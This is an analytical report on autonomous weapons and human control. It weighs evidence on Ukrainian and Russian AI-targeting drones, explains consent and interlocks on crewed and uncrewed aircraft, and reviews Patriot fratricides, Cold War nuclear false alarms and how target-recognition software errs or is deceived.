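Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. He also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting of people at the final stage. The story may still be true, and admitting to such a test carries some risk for a Ukrainian manufacturer. But the drones sent no video, so nobody watched them find or attack the soldiers. Other weapons were in use along the same front and may have killed them. Even if the drones did kill the men,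 their software may have recognised only the truck the soldiers were standing beside. The account also omits what most of the ten drones hit.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, these drones were autonomous weapons under the American definition, because people chose an area and the software chose the targets in it. It is harder to establish whether they were the first such weapons to kill anyone. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before, but it did not confirm that a drone operating autonomously had killed someone.

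### The Russian V2U

There is more physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian propeller drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence agency found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside it, a small commercial computer powerful enough to run image recognition. In June 2025 the agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were then using it near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine.

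Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that a V2U contained a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a person could have been in contact with the drone during its flight. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but CSIS reports that those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

The change matters for interpreting the most alarming V2U story. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us captured a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the attack. CSIS also suggests that the drones keep track of each other by recognising markings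 on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

The later drones are better evidence that drones select their own targets, though not just because they lack a modem. A missing modem shows that nobody was steering by radio, but a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates doesn't need one either. The V2U differs from such a missile in its recognition software, which reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. Beskrestnov says most of the data on captured drones is encrypted, but the readable part includes object names such as "tank", "vehicle" and "locomotive". A drone with no link and a list of things to recognise could well be selecting its own targets.

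Beskrestnov also points out that the V2U's storage has grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes, and concludes that its recognition models are getting bigger. This evidence is weaker because a YOLOv5 model takes up well under one gigabyte. The extra space more likely holds pictures of the ground for navigation, or recorded video.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Bondar as calling it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

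The Times relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said listed the kinds of target it could recognise.

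Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this doesn't show what they were used for. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile. The terrain images don't show target selection either, since a drone can use them only for navigation. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out that American Tomahawk missiles compared camera images with stored ones in the 1980s. The recognition code is therefore the most important evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Times reporters photographed two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

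The investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, the software was supposed to recognise the propane tanks and steer into them, but before that could happen the drone failed to clear a building and exploded beside it. So even on the Ukrainian account, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software did not misidentify civilians as a target. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building, or might have seen the people nearby and turned away.

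*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) was among the headlines that called the drone "fully autonomous". It is less clear whether the drone was autonomous under the American definition. If the operators selected one petrol station and the software only chose among its propane tanks, the drone resembles the bomb that a B-52 crew dropped on a chosen column of Iraqi tanks, and it could count as semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who called for a binding treaty a few days before talks in Geneva, wrote that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The investigators' account suggests that they also selected a place.

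Adding a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and changing the software can apparently turn a basic Molniya into a drone that looks for its own target. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

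### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* says both that nobody has fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims contradict each other only if the two terms mean the same thing. The paper defines end-to-end autonomy as the ability to take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. No public evidence shows a V2U or a Molniya doing all of that. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the destination and loaded the terrain images before launch.

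Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon has to do much less to count as autonomous. A late-model V2U would qualify if it attacks whatever it finds that matches its list, and the captured hardware and software suggest that it does. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Russia has probably used autonomous weapons in combat, but not that it has drones that can run a whole mission by themselves. CSIS is more careful in its longer report on Russia, saying that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and describing the overall result as "functional independence at the tactical edge".

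An independent laboratory could make that "probably" firmer by examining the code from a captured drone and publishing what triggers an attack. So far, almost all the physical evidence has come through Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have the wreckage but are at war with the country that built the drones. Russia's launches of V2Us and AI-equipped Molniyas have not been publicly counted, so nobody can say how often these drones hit what their makers intended.

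## Who or what authorises the release of a weapon

Attacking with a V2U involves no separate decision to release a weapon, because the drone is the weapon and attacks by flying into its target. An aircraft that carries weapons can find a target without attacking it. Before a bomb or missile leaves the aircraft, someone or something has to accept the target, check that the attack is within the permitted area and time and that the weapon can reach the target, satisfy the interlocks, and give consent. An interlock is a hardware or software condition that must be met before the weapon can leave the aircraft or arm itself.

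### Six steps on a crewed bomber

Suppose a B-52 is about to drop a satellite-guided bomb to support troops on the ground. A controller with the troops reads out the target's coordinates or sends them by data link, and the crew checks them and loads them into the bomb. The crew then checks the target against its orders, which may rule out some areas and buildings, or any attack after a certain time. Software can draw those limits on a map, but applying them is mostly the crew's job.

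A computer uses the aircraft's height and speed and the wind to calculate the region of sky from which the bomb can glide to the target coordinates. It shows the crew when the aircraft is inside that region.

Interlocks then block release unless the bay doors are open, the master arming switch is on, and the bomb has signalled that it is working and has its target. The standard American connection between aircraft and weapon also has a separate line for release consent, so a stray data message can't start a launch by itself.

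A crew member gives consent, usually with a switch or button, and the computer can then set the exact moment of release. As early as the Second World War, the Norden bombsight dropped bombs automatically once the bombardier had lined up the target. Even after release, the bomb isn't yet armed. American safety standards require at least two independent locks in a fuze, and at least one must stay closed until the launch has begun.

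All these checks can pass when the coordinates are wrong, because the interlocks can confirm that the bomb has coordinates but not whose position they describe. On 5 December 2001, an American controller near Kandahar in Afghanistan used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, and the controller passed those coordinates to a B-52. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. In March 2002, the Washington Post traced the error to the battery change.

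### The same steps without a crew

The nearest American equivalent without a crew is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The table compares it with a bomber, using what the Air Force and the manufacturers have published.

| Step | Crewed bomber | Collaborative combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Target accepted | The crew checks and loads it | Software receives a target track and an operator assigns the attack |
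| Area and time checked | Mostly the crew, helped by maps and mission data | Software can apply limits that people set; the details are not public |
| Weapon within reach | Software | Software |
| Interlocks satisfied | Hardware and software, plus switches that the crew sets | Hardware and software; the operator's part is not public |
| Consent given | Someone on board | An operator elsewhere, by data link |
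| Weapon released | The crew or software | Software, after the operator's order |

Software handles much of the targeting and release process on both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The biggest change on an uncrewed aircraft is that human consent has to be sent by radio, which an enemy can jam. There is also nobody on board to notice something odd in the last seconds, such as an airliner crossing behind the target.

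How long the consent lasts also matters. A bomber crew usually gives it seconds before release. An operator could instead tell an uncrewed aircraft to attack a particular jet as soon as it comes within reach, perhaps several minutes later. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous, but more time would pass between the decision and the launch. If the operator consented to attacks on any hostile jet that entered an area during the next ten minutes, the weapon would be autonomous.

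### Approval, veto and silence

A human in the loop has to approve each attack, while a human on the loop can only veto it. On an ordinary day the two designs can look the same, with one person watching a screen. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because the link has failed or because they are busy or haven't understood the situation, the attack is stopped in a system that requires approval but goes ahead in one that only allows a veto.

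In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) links the danger to the time between a failure and its correction. If a machine waits after each task, a person can catch a fault before the next one begins. A supervised machine keeps going while the operator works out what is wrong and the order to stop reaches it. If it attacks every ten seconds and the operator needs 40 seconds to respond, it will make about four more attacks in that time. In the worst case Scharre considers, a weapon that no one can stop keeps attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

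An aircraft that waits for an operator's answer misses good targets when nobody can answer. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, five of them mistaken, and the link to the operator works 80 per cent of the time. When the link works, the operator stops 60 per cent of the mistaken attacks and none of the correct ones.

| | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | 76 | 1.6 |
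| Operator may only veto | 95 | 2.6 |
| Operator must approve, but never refuses | 76 | 4 |
| Operator may only veto, but never does | 95 | 5 |

In this example, the veto results in 19 more correct attacks and, on average, one more mistaken one. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the mistaken attack hits, which could be an empty truck or an airliner.

The bottom two rows matter more for the argument about human control. If the operator always says yes, five per cent of attacks are mistakes under either design, the same as the software's error rate. Approval then reduces the number of attacks but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

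Designers also have to decide what an aircraft does when it loses contact. It can circle and try to reconnect, fly home by a stored route, or continue the mission. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets when communications fail. They may still attack a target that an operator has already selected. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or seek further instructions if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. It can't seek instructions without a link, so it must break off.

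### Golden Horde: bombs with a playbook

People can also give most of their instructions before the flight. The US Air Force tried this in Golden Horde, a programme in which several bombs shared information by radio and divided targets among themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) took an existing guided bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb, and added a radio, a processor and a seeker that could find GPS jammers.

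AFRL's *GOLDEN HORDE COLOSSEUM* compares the software to a playbook in American football. Each "play" is a group behaviour that stored conditions switch on or off. In testing, for example, the bombs learned to arrive at the target at the same moment. Planners choose which plays are acceptable for a mission and load rules of engagement, which set out what the bombs may and may not do and what should happen if they find no acceptable option. The bombs can therefore change their plan without human input, but only by picking from options that people have already approved.

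The first flight test, on 15 December 2020, showed why that last rule matters. An F-16 dropped two of the bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer with their seekers. Applying the stored rules, their software determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target and jointly selected two others. But according to AFRL, the weapon software had been loaded improperly, so the targeting commands never reached the steering system. Both bombs fell on a fail-safe location that planners had set in advance.

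A bomb can't fly home, so its default has to be a place on the ground. The default worked in this test because the navigation system already held safe coordinates and received nothing to replace them. It would have helped less if the fault had sent wrong coordinates instead of none, because the steering system could have followed them as if they were correct.

The team fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included the real hardware. On 19 February 2021, four bombs detected a target that had just appeared, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times (AFRL, 2021). In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s dropped six bombs over New Mexico. A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target during their flight, and two of them hit a single location together (AFRL). This showed that people could still redirect the bombs after release,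 at least over a working radio link on a test range.

AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous, but gave two different reasons. On its programme page, it says they can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator selected during planning, which is close to the test in Directive 3000.09. In its account of the first flight, it instead said the bombs were semi-autonomous because they obeyed stored rules and approved plays. The second reason isn't enough, because a weapon can obey written rules and still choose its own targets. The public account of the February test doesn't say whether an operator had already selected the target that appeared during the flight, so outsiders can't tell which description fits the test.

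The Air Force did not plan to field the technology on this bomb. After the flights, Golden Horde became a digital environment for developing and testing other cooperative weapons.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that such weapons should be controlled by setting limits in advance, because close control of every action is micromanagement and wastes the advantages of autonomy. They prefer a model that many Western armies already claim to use, in which a commander explains the aim, sets limits and accepts a level of risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the order. Under this model, Golden Horde's playbook would be the order and its bombs the subordinates.

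The comparison helps explain why a commander may be responsible for an attack without approving each shot. It works less well when the plan no longer makes sense. An officer who arrives to find refugees in the target area can understand that the commander would not want the attack. A Golden Horde bomb could respond to them only if its sensors could detect them and a planner had written a rule for that case. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of the principles of this kind of command.

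### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force has promised a stricter rule for its new uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). When it announced their first live missile firing in July 2026, it said that the "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator would decide to release a weapon. The same announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapon programmes, as saying the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

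The two statements are compatible if the operator chooses the target and orders the shot, and the aircraft then gets into position, runs its checks and fires. Mark Shushnar of Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A that fired the missile, described the test this way. He said the aircraft took off, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired as instructed (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). But "parameters" might mean only a height and speed for the shot, or it might cover a choice among targets, and the Air Force has not published a list.

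The Air Force also stated that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". It can design an aircraft that won't fire without an order, but constant control also requires a working radio link. The Air Force can't guarantee that, and it is buying these jets for places where an enemy will try to jam the link. It does not appear to have published what the aircraft does when the link fails, including whether the aircraft would finish an attack already ordered by an operator.

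In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It separately chose six companies that could supply the "mission autonomy" software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month competitions, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its crews' needs in practice.

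All suppliers must follow a government-owned design standard so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. By late February 2026, the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy systems in tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported that RTX Collins and Shield AI had begun semi-autonomous flights under the standard.

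Factories are therefore building the aircraft before the Air Force has settled on the main software that will run their missions. The public also doesn't know which part of the system checks for human consent. If the suppliers' software does this, testers would need to test the check again whenever the Air Force changed supplier or installed a major update. A separate check built into the aircraft would be easier to keep unchanged.

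The July shot used a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, against a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. In November the General Atomics prototype, the YFQ-42A, fired the same type of missile at another digital target. It was the first of the two prototypes to fire from inside a weapons bay (D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

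Both tests showed that an order could reach the aircraft and that the missile could leave it safely. Earlier flights with inert missiles had checked whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands "precisely", according to an Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Because the target was digital, there was no real aircraft to identify and no nearby airliner to confuse with it. Turkey and Australia went further in December 2025, when a Turkish Kizilelma fired at a real target drone and an Australian MQ-28 hit one, although a target drone on a test range is still easy to recognise.

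The Air Force intends fighter pilots to give many of the orders. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, through patrols and simulated attacks (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, 2026). Anduril's account of the July shot mentions only "an operator", so it doesn't show that a pilot busy flying a fighter can also judge an uncrewed jet's target. That pilot might have a few seconds to look at a symbol on a screen and accept or reject the software's assessment of the target.

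### What supervision did at the Patriot batteries

American soldiers operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, were in a similar position during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's software compares an object's speed, height and path, measured by radar, with stored criteria and labels the object as an aircraft or a type of missile. The system can run in a mode where the crew orders each launch or in one where it fires by itself unless someone stops it.

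On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They launched a missile and killed both men on the jet, Kevin Main and David Williams.

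The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also criticised the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had.

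The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

A person approved that launch, so both human approval and the software failed. The crew's approval was a weak check because almost everything they knew about the Tornado came from the system that had misclassified it. They also showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's answer and miss signs that it is wrong, which came partly from what the Army had taught them.

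Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had wrongly shown an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the system was in automatic mode, but its launchers had been on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and once they were, the system fired without a separate order to launch.

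By this account, the launchers could not fire on standby, so the crew in effect approved a launch by changing their status to ready. After that, the crew could only veto a launch, and had almost no time to do so. An operator who thinks there is one more step before launch may treat "ready" as a precaution, although it is the last decision a human has to make.

A similar accident nearly happened between the two shootdowns. An American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar. The shot damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

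In a report released in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done its main job well. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Over about the same period, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software and displays as well as the training. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of the air picture.

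John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for years, similarly concluded that the Army had automated much of the crew's work without thinking enough about what was left for them to do, and then had not trained them well enough to question the results. Adding a person to watch the screen didn't solve this, because someone who sees correct results from the software day after day gets little practice at spotting a wrong one.

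In an April 2026 report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of supervision often turns into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and their system would probably have been exempt. A five-second minimum might stop people from approving targets without looking at them, but it wouldn't give them evidence they lack.

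More time helps if new information can arrive during it. With another minute, the operators might have seen the Tornado turn towards its base, and a working data link might have shown them a friendly aircraft on that route. ARI also proposes that suppliers document their training data and known failures before winning a contract, which could at least help operators recognise when to be suspicious. For the F-22 pilot supervising an uncrewed jet, a second source of identification, such as the fighter's own radar or another aircraft's view of the target, would be a much more useful safeguard than a confirmation button beside the software's label.

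A Patriot crew that questions every warning, however, may let a real missile through, and the nine engagements in 2003 suggest that trusting the system was often right. The argument for automatic fire is strongest when missiles arrive faster than people can judge them, and much weaker for a bomber or an uncrewed jet that can turn away and come back for another look.

### Nuclear-armed bombers

During the Cold War, American bombers had a stricter rule than any on a Patriot launcher for what to do when no order arrived. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, feared that Soviet missiles would destroy them on the ground, so it wanted them in the air within minutes of a warning. Because a warning could be false, a procedure called launch under positive control let the bombers take off and fly towards the Soviet Union, but required them to turn back at a set point unless they received a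 coded order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore turn back. A crew that did receive the order had to check that it was genuine.

Requiring a positive order to attack separated the launch of the aircraft, which commanders could reverse, from the irreversible decision to release a weapon. Commanders could therefore launch the aircraft on uncertain evidence. They could not do the same with a ballistic missile, which cannot be recalled. The rule also meant that an enemy who jammed the radios or destroyed the command posts might prevent the attack. Planners kept the rule and added backup command posts, some of them airborne.

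On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, nuclear bombers also prepared to take off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles and found nothing. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that test data had got into the live warning computers.

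On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The numbers kept changing, and different command posts saw different ones. NORAD's own sensors showed no attack, so commanders told the crews to shut down the engines. The false alarm happened again three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning system continually sent test messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

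Like the Patriot soldiers, crews responded to these warnings by following their training and acting quickly. But the bombers were still several decisions away from using a weapon, and officers could check the screens against separate sensors. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had neither advantage. The 1980 fault also lasted long enough to produce obvious contradictions. A more consistent false attack, or one that also appeared in the sensor data, would have been harder to dismiss.

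American bombers came off round-the-clock nuclear alert in September 1991, so a warning today would not send crews to aircraft already loaded with nuclear weapons. The Air Force could put the bombers back on alert. The B-21 will also have a nuclear role, and General Robin Rand, then in charge of the Air Force's bombers, told Congress in 2016 that it should have people on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

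The most detailed American commitment on human control is the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because the failures of 1979 and 1980 were in the warnings, before anyone had to decide on an attack. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a narrower statement in November 2024, agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

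The posture review is one administration's policy, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. In December 2024, Congress added a related statement of policy to the annual defence law, saying that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The statement carries no penalty, and some members of Congress have proposed a firmer ban. None of these texts sets out how much time or independent evidence the people in the loop should have.

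## How weapons pick the wrong target

A weapon that finds its own target compares its sensor data with a stored description. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) calls this description a target profile. A false match can lead directly to an attack in an autonomous weapon, but in a decision support system it does harm only if people act on it.

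A false match can happen because the sensor misreads an object, the object resembles nothing in the stored data, or an opponent has deceived the recogniser. Even when everything on board works, a weapon can hit the wrong target if its stored information about the target is out of date. A better camera would help with only some of these errors.

### Four sources of error

A sensor can misread an object when the signal is poor or comes from something else. In 1972, American mines exploded off North Vietnam, probably because they registered a solar storm as a ship. Infrared cameras show differences in temperature, so a vehicle's outline can fade around dawn and dusk, when the vehicle is about as warm as the ground behind it. A second sensor that works on a different principle often helps.

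A weapon can misidentify an unfamiliar object even in a perfectly clear picture. Many image recognisers divide a score of 100 per cent among the labels they were trained on. If the only labels are "tank", "truck" and "car", the three scores for a combine harvester must still add up to 100 per cent, and "tank" may get the highest. Designers can add an "unknown" label or have the weapon ignore low scores, but unfamiliar objects sometimes get high scores. Written rules can fail in a similar way. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a British jet flying home met them.

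An opponent can deceive target-recognition software by hiding a real target or building a false one. Both happen on the battlefield, after the weapon has been developed, unlike sabotage of the training data.

Outdated target information is the hardest error for the weapon itself to detect. If planners load the coordinates of a barracks that has since become a clinic, a missile guided by coordinates will accurately hit the clinic.

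### How often a "recognised" target is a real one

Engineers use three main numbers to describe a recogniser. The detection rate is the share of valid targets that the software recognises as targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other objects that it mistakes for targets. Precision is the share of its identifications that are correct. Some tests count false alarms per hour or per square kilometre instead, so figures from different tests may not be comparable.

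Suppose a weapon searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets. Its detection rate is 95 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. It finds 19 of the 20 targets and wrongly identifies about 20 of the other 980 objects as targets. Roughly half of the objects it identifies as targets are therefore not valid ones.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are valid targets:

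precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A manufacturer can measure *d* and *f* on a test range, but *p* depends on where and when people use the weapon. The same software therefore gives very different results in different places.

| Place | Objects | Valid targets | Correct identifications | False identifications | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty sea | 5 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.1 or fewer | About 99% |
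| The example above | 1,000 | 20 | 19 | About 20 | About 49% |
| City | 10,000 | 20 | 19 | About 200 | About 9% |

In the city, ten out of eleven identifications are wrong, although the software is unchanged. To reach 90 per cent precision there, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 50 to about one in 4,700.

The sea looks safe in the table because four of the five ships are enemy warships. If those warships have left and five fishing boats have arrived, there is an almost 10 per cent chance that the software misidentifies at least one boat as a warship, and any target it identifies will be a fishing boat. A sea with little civilian traffic therefore suits an autonomous weapon only if the people who launch it are right that the enemy is there.

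Designers can cut false alarms by requiring a higher score before the software accepts a target. Suppose that lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent and the detection rate to 80 per cent. In the area with 1,000 objects, the weapon would find 16 targets and make about two false identifications. Precision rises to 89 per cent, but the weapon misses four targets where it used to miss one. Those extra misses are probably acceptable for a bomber attacking trucks but may not be for a warship defending itself against missiles.

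A second, independent sensor can do better still. If it has the original error rates and the weapon attacks only when both sensors agree, the weapon finds 18 of the 20 targets and makes a false identification in fewer than half of its searches of such an area. Even in the city, precision would be about 82 per cent. But these figures assume that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, which isn't true of two cameras looking through the same fog or two recognisers trained on the same pictures.

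### Weather, angle and unfamiliar vehicles

Error rates also change with the conditions. Armed forces publish very little about this, especially recent figures. The clearest public numbers for a fielded American system concern Maven, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting software. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Bloomberg published these Pentagon data in 2024. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do now.

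These accuracy figures are also incomplete, because they don't show how many false alarms the software raised. A fall of that size would still matter. If bad weather cut the detection rate in the 1,000-object example from 95 to 30 per cent and left the false-alarm rate alone, the weapon would find six targets and still make about 20 false identifications, so fewer than a quarter of its identifications would be right. A weapon that stopped identifying anything in bad weather would be less useful but much safer.

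The viewing angle matters because a recogniser works from a flat picture. A warship 150 metres long and 20 metres wide appears 150 metres across from the side but only 20 from the bow. A missile that approaches from an unplanned direction, perhaps after flying around an air-defence radar, may view the ship from an angle that its target library covers poorly.

Researchers can measure how changed conditions affect target recognition by training a model under one set of conditions and testing it under another. In 2025 a Chinese team released ATRNet-STAR, a set of more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle, for such tests. Models generally did much worse when the surroundings or the viewing angle differed from those in training. These results are useful evidence of a weakness, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of a particular missile, which may use other sensors and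 better data.

When a weapon meets a new type of object, its software may not detect that anything is wrong. Software can measure how fog lowers the contrast of a whole picture, but a new model of farm tractor appears in a sharp picture, and the software may mistake it for a target with high confidence. Developers can add the tractor to the training data only after somebody notices the error, and there may be nobody to do so if the drones send back no video, as in the reported test near Bakhmut.

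Reports from Ukraine suggest that camouflage is a bigger obstacle than weather. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting picks up "less than half of the targets" because the Russians camouflage them. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and no published test supports it. It covers only missed targets, not how often the software picks the wrong one.

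### Tyres and painted bombers

In the summer of 2023, satellite pictures of Engels air base in southern Russia showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers. Observers disagreed about why. Some thought the tyres might absorb fragments from small drones or change how the aircraft looked to an infrared camera. A NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed they were meant to protect against drones but didn't know if they would work.

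The best public evidence that the tyres had another purpose came a year later, in September 2024, from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East. She said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. That makes technical sense, because the tyres break up the straight edges that help a missile's software match its camera picture to a stored one. Rubber also warms and cools at a different rate from aluminium, which changes the infrared picture. But Moore was an American official explaining a Russian practice. Russia has not published its reasons, and it may have had more than one.

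It is even harder to tell whether the tyres work. Videos of Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 show Ukrainian drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings, but pilots were flying many of the drones by video link, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The videos would be good evidence that the tyres don't work only if software had chosen the aircraft by itself. There seems to be no public test of a Ukrainian missile's seeker against the same aircraft with and without tyres.

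Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the concrete at Engels. An outline could pass for an aircraft in an ordinary overhead photograph, but it has no height and no engines that stay warm after a flight. A sensor that measures height would reject it, as the laser on the later Sensor Fuzed Weapon should. A painted bomber is therefore most likely to fool people or software working from satellite pictures, or a simple camera approaching from a steep angle.

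Decoys can fool people as well. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Drone operators had apparently reported the copies as real.

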